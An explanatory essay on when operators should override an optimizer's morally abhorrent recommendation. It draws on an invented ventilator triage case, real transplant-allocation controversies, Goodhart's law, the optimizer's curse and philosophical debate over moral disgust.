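# When operators should override an optimizer's recommendation they find morally abhorrent

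## What is a moral override?

A moral override happens when the person who must carry out a system's recommendation refuses because they judge the recommended act wrong. The system's forecasts may still be accurate. Such conflicts arise wherever an institution uses a calculation to rank the options and leaves a person to act on the result. Hospitals do this when they ration intensive care, and some armies, courts and child protection agencies do it with software. Laws and guidelines often let people override a system without specifying when they should. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) argues against leaving clinicians to work out for themselves when they should override a system, as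 such provisions do.

### The ventilator case

Later sections return to the following invented case. An epidemic has left a hospital without a spare ventilator. The hospital's allocation software maximizes expected life-years, which it calculates by multiplying each patient's chance of survival by the years the patient would have left after surviving.

| | Chance of survival with the ventilator | Further years if he survives | Expected life-years |
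|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, on the ventilator now | 55% | 8 | 4.4 |
| Patient B, just arrived | 70% | 20 | 14 |

Two men, A and B, will each die without the machine. The software recommends moving it from A to B, which would add 9.6 expected life-years. The doctor who would have to disconnect A finds doing so abhorrent.

Real triage plans come close to this. *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions*, a review of early COVID-19 guidelines for intensive care, found thirteen that expressly commit to maximizing benefit for the greatest possible number of people. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* found that 22 guidelines (85% of those reviewed) discussed withdrawing a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

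The software is an *optimizer*, which is any procedure, including a committee's paper scoring sheet, that ranks the available actions by a stated objective and recommends the one that ranks highest. The *objective* is the quantity the optimizer maximizes, here expected life-years. A *constraint* is a limit that an action may not cross however well it scores, and this software has none that protects a patient already on a ventilator. The doctor is the *operator*, the person who must carry out, approve or refuse the recommendation. An *override* is the operator's decision not to follow it. Keeping A on the ventilator because somebody had mistyped his blood results would be an override, but not a moral one.

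### Refusing, blocking, substituting, holding

A doctor who says "I won't do it" can mean several things. The doctor might refuse to take part and leave the disconnection to a colleague, in which case A may still lose the machine within the hour. Some plans include a similar separation. Fifteen of the American guidelines recommended triage committees independent of patient care, partly to spare bedside clinicians moral distress, the strain of believing one knows the right act and being prevented from doing it.

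Blocking the act is a larger step. The doctor keeps A connected and stops anyone else from disconnecting him. This requires authority over the ward as well as a moral objection, and it makes the doctor answerable for what happens to B. A doctor could also substitute another act, such as transferring B to a hospital with a free machine or tossing a coin between the two men. The coin toss gives each man an equal chance but yields 4.8 fewer expected life-years than the software's choice.

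The remaining possibility is a *hold*, a pause that keeps options open while somebody reviews the recommendation. A pause is a hold only while those options stay open. In April 2020 the Medical Defence Union, which advises British doctors on legal risk, told its members not to withdraw life-saving treatment that was in a patient's interests unless a court had first ruled the withdrawal lawful. Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020) replied in *Is withdrawing treatment really more problematic than withholding treatment?* that patients would deteriorate and die while they waited for the ruling. If staff can keep B alive by hand for half an hour, the doctor can hold the recommendation for that long, after which the hold becomes a block.

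### Disagreement about facts and about values

Most writing on overrides concerns accuracy. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, a typical example, describes people who stick with their own forecasts when a demonstrably better algorithm is available. It also describes the astronaut John Glenn, who took manual control of his capsule when its automatic steering failed in orbit. Glenn had the same goal as the engineers who built the controls, which was to bring the capsule down safely.

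The doctor who says "A's chances are better than it says" disagrees about the facts, but correcting A's chances can't change the ranking. Even if A were certain to survive, he would score 8 against B's 14. To reverse the ranking by changing one estimate, the doctor would have to show that A has more than 25 years ahead of him or that B's chance of survival is below 22%. Which factual errors matter depends on the objective. If the hospital had chosen to maximize the number of survivors instead, it would be enough to show that A's chance is above 70%.

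"A may not be treated this way" is a different kind of claim, because no blood test could support or refute it. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to assume that every number in the table is correct and ask whether the objection still holds. If it does, the disagreement is at least partly about values. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, while conflicting interests may call for negotiation, and that people can rank values differently without anyone having made an error.

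In practice, disagreements about facts and values come mixed. Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, while the physician would rather watch and wait. She thinks the patient is stable, which is a factual judgment. The patient also dreads bleeding after bad experiences with such drugs, and how much that dread should count is a value judgment. Pozzi and colleagues review three existing proposals for such conflicts (defer to the machine, overrule it, or ask a second physician) and argue that choosing well among them requires first working out what kind of disagreement it is.

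People also present one kind as the other, often without noticing. Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, studied 41 clinicians and ethicists in Washington state who practised sorting patients only by their chance of surviving to discharge. Yet participants sometimes moved a case up or down a category for reasons they thought ethically relevant, such as pregnancy or how long the patient would need the machine. The moral judgment is then recorded as a prognosis, so reviewers can't identify or challenge it.

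### Five explanations of an abhorrent recommendation

An operator who finds a recommendation abhorrent does not yet know whether the system is at fault, the operator is, or neither is. At least five explanations fit the ventilator case.

The optimizer's data may be bad. In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran New York's guideline, which sorts patients by a score of organ failure, on the records of 674 people ventilated during the worst weeks of spring 2020. In the simulation, 44.4% of the patients who lost ventilators would have survived by keeping them, compared with 34.8% survival among the patients who received those ventilators. The difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance (P = .06), but it is the opposite of what a rule meant to save the most lives should produce. Walsh and colleagues attribute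 much of it to crude sorting, since the guideline drew no distinctions within its lowest priority class. Missing data caused further errors because the simulation counted a missing organ score as normal, which made some very sick people look well. Of the patients placed in the top priority class on arrival, 30.7% lacked three or more of the six component scores, and only a fifth of those survived. A doctor who objected to such a transfer could have been right by the guideline's own standard. The remedy is to correct the inputs or the scoring and rerun the calculation, which requires no moral argument.

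Or the objective may leave out a value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes systems that perform as designed while optimizing signals that diverge from what people value. *Computer knows best?* (2019) uses the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology to raise concerns about fixed, covert value judgments in software that recommends treatment. Counting life-years is itself a value judgment, because it favours the young. Germany's national ethics council, the Deutscher Ethikrat, held in *Solidarity and Responsibility during the Coronavirus Crisis* (2020) that the state may not classify lives by age or predicted lifespan. Removing life-years from the objective would not save A, though, because B is also more likely to survive. A would keep the ventilator if the objective gave enough weight to the fact that he is already under treatment. For example,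 if the hospital subtracted 10 life-years for taking a machine from a patient who is using it, B's score would fall to 4, below A's 4.4. Whoever owns the objective has to make that change, because an override at the bedside settles only one case and the software will recommend the same thing next time.

A penalty of 10 life-years would not always protect A, however. A third patient with an 80% chance and 30 years ahead would score 24, or 14 after the penalty, and A would still lose the machine. If the doctor thinks that would be just as wrong, the system lacks a constraint, and no reweighting will supply it. German law had such a constraint from December 2022. The statute let doctors allocate scarce intensive care by short-term survival chances but forbade them to take it from a patient who already had it. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the statute void in 2025 because the federal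 government lacked the power to regulate triage, but did not rule on whether the ban was right (Library of Congress, 2025, *Germany*). *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation* considers a cruder example of a missing constraint, in which authorities might put every ventilator in a chronic-care facility into the common pool, including those the residents depend on. When a constraint is missing, an operator should refuse to carry out the act and press for a written rule, since better data will only produce the same recommendation with more confidence.

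There may also be nothing wrong with the recommendation except how it feels. *Simulation of the mortality after different ex ante (secondary) and ex post* triage methods found that repeatedly reassigning intensive care by survival odds lowered mortality in every patient group simulated, including disabled people. If that holds outside the simulation, a ban that spares doctors a dreadful act leads to more deaths among the people the German law was meant to protect. The right response is then to carry out the recommendation and look after the person who has to do it, because overriding it would let B die to relieve the doctor's distress.

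Finally, the operator may be biased. The doctor may have looked after A for two weeks and met his family, but seen B for only ten minutes. Objecting to taking a ventilator from any patient still benefiting from it is a principle, possibly a mistaken one, but a doctor who objects only when the patient is familiar is biased. The remedy is to hand the decision to someone who has treated neither man. This is only a partial remedy, because Butler and colleagues found that people advocated for patients even when they had met none of them and had only a sheet of anonymous data. Participants caught themselves arguing for the best conceivable prognosis, and several said they chose the more optimistic category whenever they were unsure. They found it useful to have an ethicist in the room who asked whether they were treating like cases alike.

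### Why the doctor may be mistaken

Ethicists disagree about the ventilator case, so the doctor cannot assume that the software is at fault because its recommendation is revolting. Cameron and colleagues discuss a very similar case, in which John, 75, has been on a ventilator for two weeks when Arthur, 55 and otherwise healthy, arrives and no machine is free. Cameron and colleagues would allow doctors to move the ventilator from John to Arthur. They argue that the timing of an event cannot by itself matter morally, so arriving first gives John no stronger claim. They add that leaving John connected is also a decision, and it deprives Arthur of his chance to live. They also warn that if doctors believe they can never take a patient off a ventilator, they may stop putting doubtful cases on, leaving machines unused while people die.

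Opponents argue that stopping treatment differs from not starting it. The Deutscher Ethikrat separates triage *ex ante*, where patients compete for a free ventilator, from triage *ex post*, where all the ventilators are in use. A patient turned away in the first case dies of the disease, because nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Ending a treatment that is still medically indicated in order to save someone else is, in the council's view, "not objectively legal", although it expected courts to be lenient with a doctor who had followed transparent and defensible criteria. *On the ethics of withholding and withdrawing medical treatment* sets out the causal argument that switching off a ventilator causes the patient's death, while never starting ventilation does not. Cameron and colleagues answer with an English judgment that treated switching off a ventilator as part of an omission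 to ventilate. That may settle how a court classifies the act, but it is less likely to persuade the person who has to switch the machine off.

The dispute is partly about how much weight to give doctors' reactions. *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* defends the view that withdrawing and withholding treatment are ethically equivalent against the philosopher Lars Ursin, who objects that it shows too little respect for the intuitions of practising health professionals. Those intuitions vary. Strand, Sandman and colleagues (2022), in *Withdrawing or withholding treatments in health care rationing*, note that ethicists commonly accept the equivalence while practitioners and legislation generally do not. But when Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger (2026) interviewed 26 German military and civilian physicians for *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*, all of them supported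 ex post triage (withdrawing treatment from one patient to give it to another) in an absolute emergency. None spoke from experience, since no German hospital had to do this during the pandemic. The *Israeli Position Paper* reports that the national commission that produced it discussed the question at length and split roughly in half.

Members of the public are divided too, though they lean towards the transfer. In three of the four scenarios in a British survey, *Which factors should be included in triage?*, a clear majority would take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with a better prognosis. But in every scenario, somewhat fewer people chose the patient with the better prognosis than when they were asked who should get the ventilator first. Participants in an American public deliberation exercise, *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, generally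 accepted removal when the patient was not improving and the machine might save another life. Some objected to removal entirely because they thought it unfair to a patient who had already met the criteria for getting a ventilator.

Much of this support concerns patients who are probably going to die anyway. John's chance of survival is under 10%, and the Israeli commission was split over patients whose chances were slim. Patient A is more likely than not to live if the doctor leaves him alone. The argument from timing still applies to him, but a doctor could consistently accept the transfer in John's case and hesitate in Patient A's.

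## Why would a working optimizer recommend something abhorrent?

The ventilator software can recommend an act that appals the staff even if it has no bugs and its figures for A and B are correct, because an optimizer compares options only by what its objective measures.

### Values the objective leaves out

The scores, 4.4 for A and 14 for B, don't reflect whether somebody has to disconnect a living man. Withdrawing care therefore has a weight of zero, and the software will recommend any amount of it for any gain in life-years. It would have made the same recommendation if B had scored 4.5, a gain of about five weeks.

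*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute means less of another. If the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the optimizer could give up a little of that attribute, use the freed resources to increase one the objective includes, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet.

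The loss may not show at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement in the objective. Overall value rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it began. Minimizing a neglected attribute isn't always harmful overall, as they note, but it becomes so when the attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains in the counted ones.

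Omissions from an optimizer's objective can look ordinary. Since 2018 an algorithm has ranked most British adults waiting for a liver by how much each would benefit from the one on offer. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that it measures benefit by comparing a patient's predicted survival over five years with and without the transplant. Later years don't count. A 30-year-old who would live three years without a new liver can therefore be credited with at most two extra years, while a 62-year-old who would live one year can be credited with four, even if the 30-year-old would go on to live for decades. A short horizon is defensible because long survival is hard to predict, but choosing one also settles a moral question about age, and a surgeon who sees only the score might not notice. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups reviewing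 the scheme wanted it to take account of quality of life as well.

When an objective leaves out something important, a better optimizer does more harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, set out conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to produce a catastrophe, even though random or simple behaviour would be safe. They also say that most known cases of systems exploiting a flawed objective have been benign, and that designers could usually repair the objective. Hospital software choosing between two patients has few ways to do anything strange. The danger grows with the number of actions a system can consider, because more of them will be ones nobody thought to rule out.

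### A penalty or a constraint

Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score actions. The ventilator software scores outcomes, so "A dead, B alive" gets the same score whether B reached the hospital first or the doctor disconnected A. A designer who thinks the difference matters has to add a penalty or constraint on withdrawing a ventilator.

A penalty for withdrawing care changes the recommendation only if it exceeds 9.6 life-years, the gap between the two men's scores. Even with a penalty of 9 life-years, the software still recommends the transfer. A constraint removes the transfer from the list before the software compares any scores, so Patient A keeps the ventilator no matter how many life-years moving it would gain.

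A designer who sets the penalty at 10 is judging that a gain of 11 life-years justifies taking a ventilator from a patient and a gain of 9 does not, and somebody may have to defend that figure to a family. The designer also accepts every withdrawal whose benefit exceeds the penalty, including some that exceed it only because benefits to several people are added together. Suppose A needs the machine for six more weeks, and three patients like B could each recover after two weeks on it, one after another. The transfer would then gain 37.6 life-years, and a penalty of 10 would be far too small to stop it.

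A constraint doesn't require the designer to assign a weight to what it protects, but it commits the designer to accepting any loss needed to satisfy it. It protects A when his chance of survival is 55%, and still protects him if that chance drops to 1%. A designer who finds that unacceptable has to write an exception for patients who are no longer benefiting and define when benefit ends.

The optimizer can still choose the best-scoring option the constraint permits, and that option may be abhorrent in a new way. Suppose A arrives first, the last ventilator is free, and the software can forecast admissions. Because nobody may take the machine back from A, giving it to him yields 4.4 life-years. Keeping it for a patient like B yields 14 multiplied by the chance that such a patient arrives in time. If that chance is above about 31%, the best-scoring option is to leave the ventilator unused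 and let A die. Without the constraint, A could use the machine until B came. Cameron and colleagues feared that doctors who could never withdraw treatment would become reluctant to start it, and here the life-year calculation leads the software to the same policy. A second rule against leaving machines idle would block this option, but the designer would then have to work out what the two rules together still allow.

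Probably no one will foresee all of this before the system is in use. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people do better if they keep revising the objective as its effects appear than if they set it once. A hospital therefore has a reason to record its doctors' objections, even when it tells them to follow the recommendation.

### Goodhart's law

A designer can also include the right value and measure it badly. Most things that matter are hard to measure directly, so objectives rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that usually go along with what people want. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it for control, which is known as Goodhart's law. The software can't warn anyone when this happens because, as *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026)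 points out, a model cannot distinguish between a proxy and the task it stands for.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can fail to achieve the intended goal, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting the highest score partly selects for luck or some irrelevant trait. A basketball team that drafted players on height alone would get players who were better than average, but not the best available. In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship holds in ordinary cases but breaks down at the extremes, which is where hard optimization leads. The tallest people alive often have medical conditions that would keep them from playing.

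*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are usually longer, but a system that learns to favour length will produce longer answers that are no more informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody with a stake in the score manipulates it.

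How much harm a proxy does depends partly on the kind of error it contains. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model in which the measured score is the true value plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), pursuing a high score still does some good, though less than the score indicates. If very large errors are more common than very large true values, the highest scores mostly reflect errors, and among the top-scoring options a higher score can go with a lower true value. A designer who checked the proxy only on ordinary cases would miss this problem, because in those cases the score correlates well with the true value.

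A documented case of harm occurred at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey. In 2007, after several serious mishaps elsewhere, the US Medicare agency set standards for transplant programs. The most important measure was the share of patients alive one year after surgery, and a program that fell too far below its expected rate could lose its federal funding. Darryl Young, 61, received a heart at Newark in September 2018 and never woke up. Six of the 38 people who received hearts there that year died within a year, so the survival rate was 84.2%, compared with about 91.5% nationally. Young's death within the year would have lowered Newark's rate to 81.6%.

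ProPublica's *Audio Shows Hospital Kept Vegetative Patient on Life Support* drew on recordings of the transplant team's meetings in 2019. The program's director, Mark Zucker, said they had to keep Young, who was in a vegetative state, alive until at least June 30, the date of the next federal report. He cautioned staff against offering the family comfort care before September, a year after the transplant. He called this "very, very unethical, immoral but unfortunately very practical", because a program that regulators had shut down would save nobody. The team used no software, but it ranked its options by their effect on one number, the one-year survival rate, and its choice was correct by that measure. The survival rate didn't reflect the patient's condition or what his family might have wanted.

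The Medicare agency investigated after the story appeared. It found that the program had placed patients in "immediate jeopardy" and required corrective plans, which the hospital carried out while disputing some of the findings, as ProPublica later reported. Young never woke up and died in September 2022.

The measure changed too, although not only because of Newark. In September 2019, shortly before the recordings came out, the agency stopped making transplant centers resubmit outcome data to keep their Medicare approval. Its stated reason, quoted in Relias Media's *CMS Publishes Final Rules to Reduce Regulatory Paperwork Burdens*, was that programs might be avoiding certain patients and letting organs go unused. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which monitors American transplant programs, still relied on the one-year figure. OPTN (2021) proposed replacing it with measures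 of care both before and after surgery, and its board approved the change that December. According to UNOS's *Two new transplant performance metrics now in effect*, the first of these measures compare a program's graft failures with the expected number, separately for the first 90 days and for days 90 to 365. A hospital can still improve its figures by getting a patient past day 365, but less of its evaluation now depends on that.

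### The optimizer's curse

Even if an optimizer has a perfect objective and its estimates are unbiased, meaning that each option's errors average out to zero, it will usually overestimate the benefit of the option it ranks highest. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write V for an option's estimated value and μ for its true value. Call the option with the highest estimate the *winner*, and the option with the highest true value the *best*. They may or may not be the same option. Then:

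V(winner) − μ(winner) ≥ V(winner) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the right-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher estimate than the winner. The errors don't affect which option is truly best, so V(best) − μ(best) averages zero. The winner's overestimate is always at least as large as this difference, so its average can't be negative. If errors can change which option wins, the average is above zero.

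The curse is worst when all the options are equally good, because the highest estimate then depends only on the errors. Suppose *n* options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is below *v* only if all *n* estimates are, which has probability Φ(v)ⁿ, where Φ(v) is the chance that a single estimate is below *v*. Differentiating gives the probability density of the highest estimate, nφ(v)Φ(v)ⁿ⁻¹, where φ is the density of a single estimate. The mean of this distribution is the expected overestimate, which is about 0.85 standard deviations with 3 options, 1.54 with 10 and 2.51 with 100.

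Real differences between the options reduce the optimizer's curse. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the effect for three options after finding a simulation error that had understated it. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the top-ranked option is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations on average and is truly the best 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.07. Errors shared by all the options also do less harm, because they don't affect the ranking.

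A large predicted benefit is usually the only argument for an abhorrent act, so the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the top-ranked option's benefit to be overestimated, weakens the case for it. Penalizing such acts doesn't remove the problem. Software that applies a penalty of 10 to withdrawals recommends one only when the estimated gain is above 10, and some estimates are that high because of an error.

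Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. It treats each estimate as noisy evidence and combines it with a *prior*, an expectation formed beforehand about what such options are usually worth. In the simplest version:

corrected value = prior mean + α × (estimate − prior mean), where α = s² / (s² + e²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the true values and *e* is the standard deviation of the errors. The noisier the estimates, the closer α is to zero and the further the correction pulls them towards the prior mean. If patients like these average 8 life-years, and both *s* and *e* are 4, then α is one half, B's 14 becomes 11, and A's 4.4 becomes 6.2. The expected gain from moving the ventilator shrinks from 9.6 life-years to 4.8, so a penalty of 5 would now be enough to protect A.

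Without a penalty, B still ranks above A. When every estimate is equally reliable, the correction narrows the gaps between scores but doesn't change their order. It can change the order when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labelled 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but their labels contained large random errors, and the highest read 60. Someone who went by the labels alone would have picked the wrong box. Even with unequal noise, B would stay ahead of A, because A's score is below the average of 8, B's is above it, and the correction only pulls each score towards 8.

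The correction requires a prior, and Ben-Haim asks where it would come from. A hospital may have years of records on pneumonia, but it has none on a disease that appeared last month. Nor can a prior supply a moral value missing from the model, because the correction only adjusts estimates of life-years. Even if the software had exact figures for how long A and B would live, leaving no error to correct, it would still give no weight to the act of disconnecting A.

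### People the operator does not see

None of this means that an abhorrent recommendation is probably wrong. Custom leaves things out too, often people. The doctor sees A every day, while the patient who will need a machine next Tuesday hasn't been identified yet and has no relatives at the hospital. A calculation can still include that patient.

Britain's liver scheme has this advantage despite its five-year horizon. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* explains that the scheme matches livers to patients nationally rather than by region, as the previous system did. A surgeon whose patient loses a liver to someone in another city sees that loss but never meets the person who received the liver. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not get worse. Some of the patients who lived would probably have died under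 an arrangement that felt more natural to the surgeons.

But anyone can justify a decision by appealing to the interests of absent people. Zucker told his team that keeping Young alive was "for the global good of the future transplant recipients". An operator needs some way to distinguish the Newark case from the liver scheme.

Operators can check whether the objective counts the people it is supposed to help. Newark's survival rate did not count future recipients. They stood to gain only because a regulator might close the program, a threat the regulator could have removed by changing its own rule. The liver scheme, by contrast, benefits an identified patient who receives the organ. The ventilator software's objective likewise counts B's life-years, which he gets only if he gets the ventilator.

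Another check is to change a morally unimportant detail of the measure and see whether the recommendation changes. A surgeon at Newark recalled an earlier lung patient who stayed in the hospital until day 366, went to rehabilitation and died that day. Nobody thinks a life stops mattering after day 365, so a plan that depends on that date aims to improve the statistic. The ventilator recommendation passes this check. If the software stopped counting after five years, as the liver score does, A would score 2.75 and B 3.5, so B would still come first. But the gain from choosing B would fall from 9.6 life-years to 0.75, and a penalty of a single life-year would then protect A.

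Outcomes that the objective doesn't use can also reveal its flaws. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The software used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a proxy for illness. Black patients had less access to care, which lowered their costs, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Researchers found the bias by comparing scores with signs of illness across many patients. A clinician looking at one patient's score could hardly have seen it, so institutions need to run such comparisons themselves rather than wait for someone to object.

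Concealment is a bad sign, and the plan at Newark depended on the family not hearing about comfort care. An objection from A's family to losing the ventilator would be much weaker evidence of a problem, because people often object to fair rules that disadvantage them. The more important test is whether the hospital could explain the rule to them and still carry it out. The liver scheme does fairly well on this test, since its reviewers asked patients for their views, although PSC Support complained that the weights in the score were unclear.

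Novelty is harder to interpret. A recommendation far outside past experience deserves a close look because the proxy may no longer track the goal there, a problem called extremal Goodhart. But a recommendation that corrects a bad custom will also look unfamiliar.

Sometimes these checks are inconclusive. On December 2, 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get higher priority for hearts from adult donors. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the old rule placed children behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older, and that the change followed pressure from doctors and families over children waiting five times as long as adults. The disparity was measurable, and other Western countries had different practices. But each heart given to a child is one that an adult on the list doesn't get,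 and children's cardiologists don't treat those adults. Waiting times alone can't show whether the old rule led to more deaths. That would require comparing deaths in both groups under each rule, and someone would still have to decide whether a child's death should count for more.

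## Is moral revulsion evidence that an act is wrong?

The ventilator doctor may find the transfer abhorrent before being able to say why. This is *moral revulsion*, a strong, fast, felt judgment that an act is wrong. It counts as evidence if people feel it more often towards wrong acts than towards comparable permissible ones. Even then, the evidence might be too weak to outweigh a large predicted benefit. Philosophers have mostly argued about revulsion under the name of disgust, and many start from an essay about cloning.

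### Kass's argument

In 1997, shortly after scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep from an adult cell, the American bioethicist Leon Kass argued that people's revulsion at human cloning was a good reason to ban it. In the expanded version of his essay, Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he adds that this is not always for the better. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

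1. Some acts are so horrible that no argument fully accounts for the horror. His examples are father-daughter incest, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder.
2. People's failure to justify their revulsion at these acts does not make it suspect.
3. Revulsion at cloning is of the same kind. Cloning repels people because they sense a violation of things they rightly hold dear, and not because it is strange or new.
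4. Widespread revulsion is therefore prima facie evidence of a violation (evidence that stands until somebody rebuts it), and the burden of argument falls entirely on those who would dismiss it as timidity or superstition.

The first step works better for some of the examples than for others. Anyone can explain that murder is wrong because it takes a life from someone who wanted to keep it. That explanation may seem mild compared with the horror people feel, but it could persuade someone who felt none. It is harder to say whom the mutilation of a corpse harms. So there are reasons that confirm revulsion in the cases where it is most obviously right, but little to check it against when such reasons are missing. Feeling revulsion at both murder and cloning therefore doesn't justify being as certain that cloning is wrong as that murder is.

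The second step is right, but only up to a point. *Repugnance as Performance Error* (May, 2016) gives the example of Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which sounds grammatical to English speakers even though they cannot explain why. But a whole society can be wrong about how to treat people, whereas English speakers could hardly all be wrong about English grammar, because it depends on how they talk.

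The third step requires people to know what their revulsion is responding to. McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, object that Kass offers no way to tell moral revulsion from a reaction to novelty, unless the two feel different, which they doubt. They quote Viscount Helmsley, who told the House of Commons in 1912 that the suffragettes' use of force was "little short of nauseating and disgusting to the whole sex". Few conservatives would say so now. Revulsion at cloning may be more durable, since opposition fell only from about 90% to 80% in 15 years by Gallup's figures, but people have not yet had the chance to get used to living among human clones.

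The conclusion combines a modest claim, that revulsion is prima facie evidence that an act is wrong, with an extreme one, that the whole burden of argument falls on the other side. The first could be true without the second. Kass accepts that doctors may overcome their repugnance at cutting into a body to protect it from something worse. If a benefit can outweigh revulsion in surgery, the two have to be compared in other cases as well. The hospital can cite a gain of 9.6 life-years from moving the ventilator, but it isn't clear from Kass's argument whether that is enough.

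### Stigma, poison and distance

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum calls disgust "especially likely to be normatively distorted" and rejects it as a guide to wrongdoing in every domain. Fischer explains in *Disgust as Heuristic* that one of her reasons is its role in dehumanizing people, as when the Nazis used the language of repugnance to help justify genocide. Disgust also spreads by contact and association, as when a child refuses food that has touched a hated vegetable, so it passes easily from an act to a person and from one person to a group. The finding stated in the title of a more recent study, *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, is consistent with this worry.

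Defenders of disgust reply that this objection would also discredit anger and empathy, which lead people astray too, and that a list of errors does not show how often disgust is wrong. Both points are fair, but the errors tend to occur when people are disgusted by a kind of person. If the doctor is reluctant to help B because B arrived drunk and filthy, that revulsion should not count as evidence that helping B is wrong. Nussbaum's examples give less reason to distrust the doctor's revulsion at disconnecting A, because it is a response to something a person is about to do to A.

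The philosopher Daniel Kelly argues from the origins of disgust that "yuck" deserves no special moral credence. In *Being Appropriately Disgusted*, Besong distinguishes two arguments in Kelly's work. The first is that disgust evolved to protect people from poisons and parasites, and that societies only later attached it to moral rules and ethnic boundaries, so what it properly responds to has nothing to do with morality. The second is that disgust is easily triggered and errs heavily towards false alarms, because eating something poisonous can kill, while refusing good food only means missing a meal.

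Besong answers that the argument from origins would undermine far too much. People can't tell by introspection which of their moral beliefs disgust has influenced, so they would have to doubt all of them, like a man who learns that scientists have altered an unknown share of his memories. Besong also points out that evolved capacities can acquire new and legitimate uses. For example, people such as Kelly use their brains to do philosophy, although human brains did not evolve for that purpose.

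The point about new uses shows that the origin of disgust doesn't determine its value as evidence, but only a record of successes would show that disgust works well in its new role. The hair-trigger argument is a reason to give disgust less weight, not to ignore it. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is still more likely to sound during a fire than on an ordinary evening. The comparison with altered memories depends on disgust having shaped a large share of people's moral beliefs, and the experiments described below make that doubtful.

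Peter Singer and Joshua Greene question moral reactions beyond disgust. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, though either act would kill one person to save five. Greene's brain-imaging work linked the refusal to push to stronger emotional reactions to harm done up close. Singer argued in 2005 that people should discount such reactions because they evolved when humans could kill only at close range, and distance makes no moral difference. This argument bears directly on the doctor, who would have to disconnect A by hand.

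In 2009 the philosopher Selim Berker replied that the brain scans and the evolutionary story contribute almost nothing to this argument. The argument depends on the premise that physical closeness is morally irrelevant, which people accept because of another intuition. Berker's reply is convincing, but it leaves Singer with a usable test. The doctor can imagine ending A's ventilation with a switch in another room, and if the act seems just as wrong, closeness isn't what makes it revolting.

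Greene has also described moral emotions as adaptations that let otherwise selfish individuals cooperate. Fischer adds that these emotions tend to benefit members of one's own group. If so, people should expect to feel too little when a stranger is harmed. The doctor's calm about the death of B, or of some future patient, is therefore poor evidence that letting them die is acceptable.

### Does disgust change moral judgments?

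Both Kass and most of his critics assume that disgust has a large effect on what people condemn. Psychologists have tested this by provoking *incidental disgust*, which is disgust unrelated to the act participants are judging. In one early experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, such as "often", and then had them rate how wrong the acts were in short stories, some of which contained the word. Other researchers used a foul smell, a filthy desk, or a film scene of a man searching an unflushed toilet. Many reported that disgusted participants judged more harshly.

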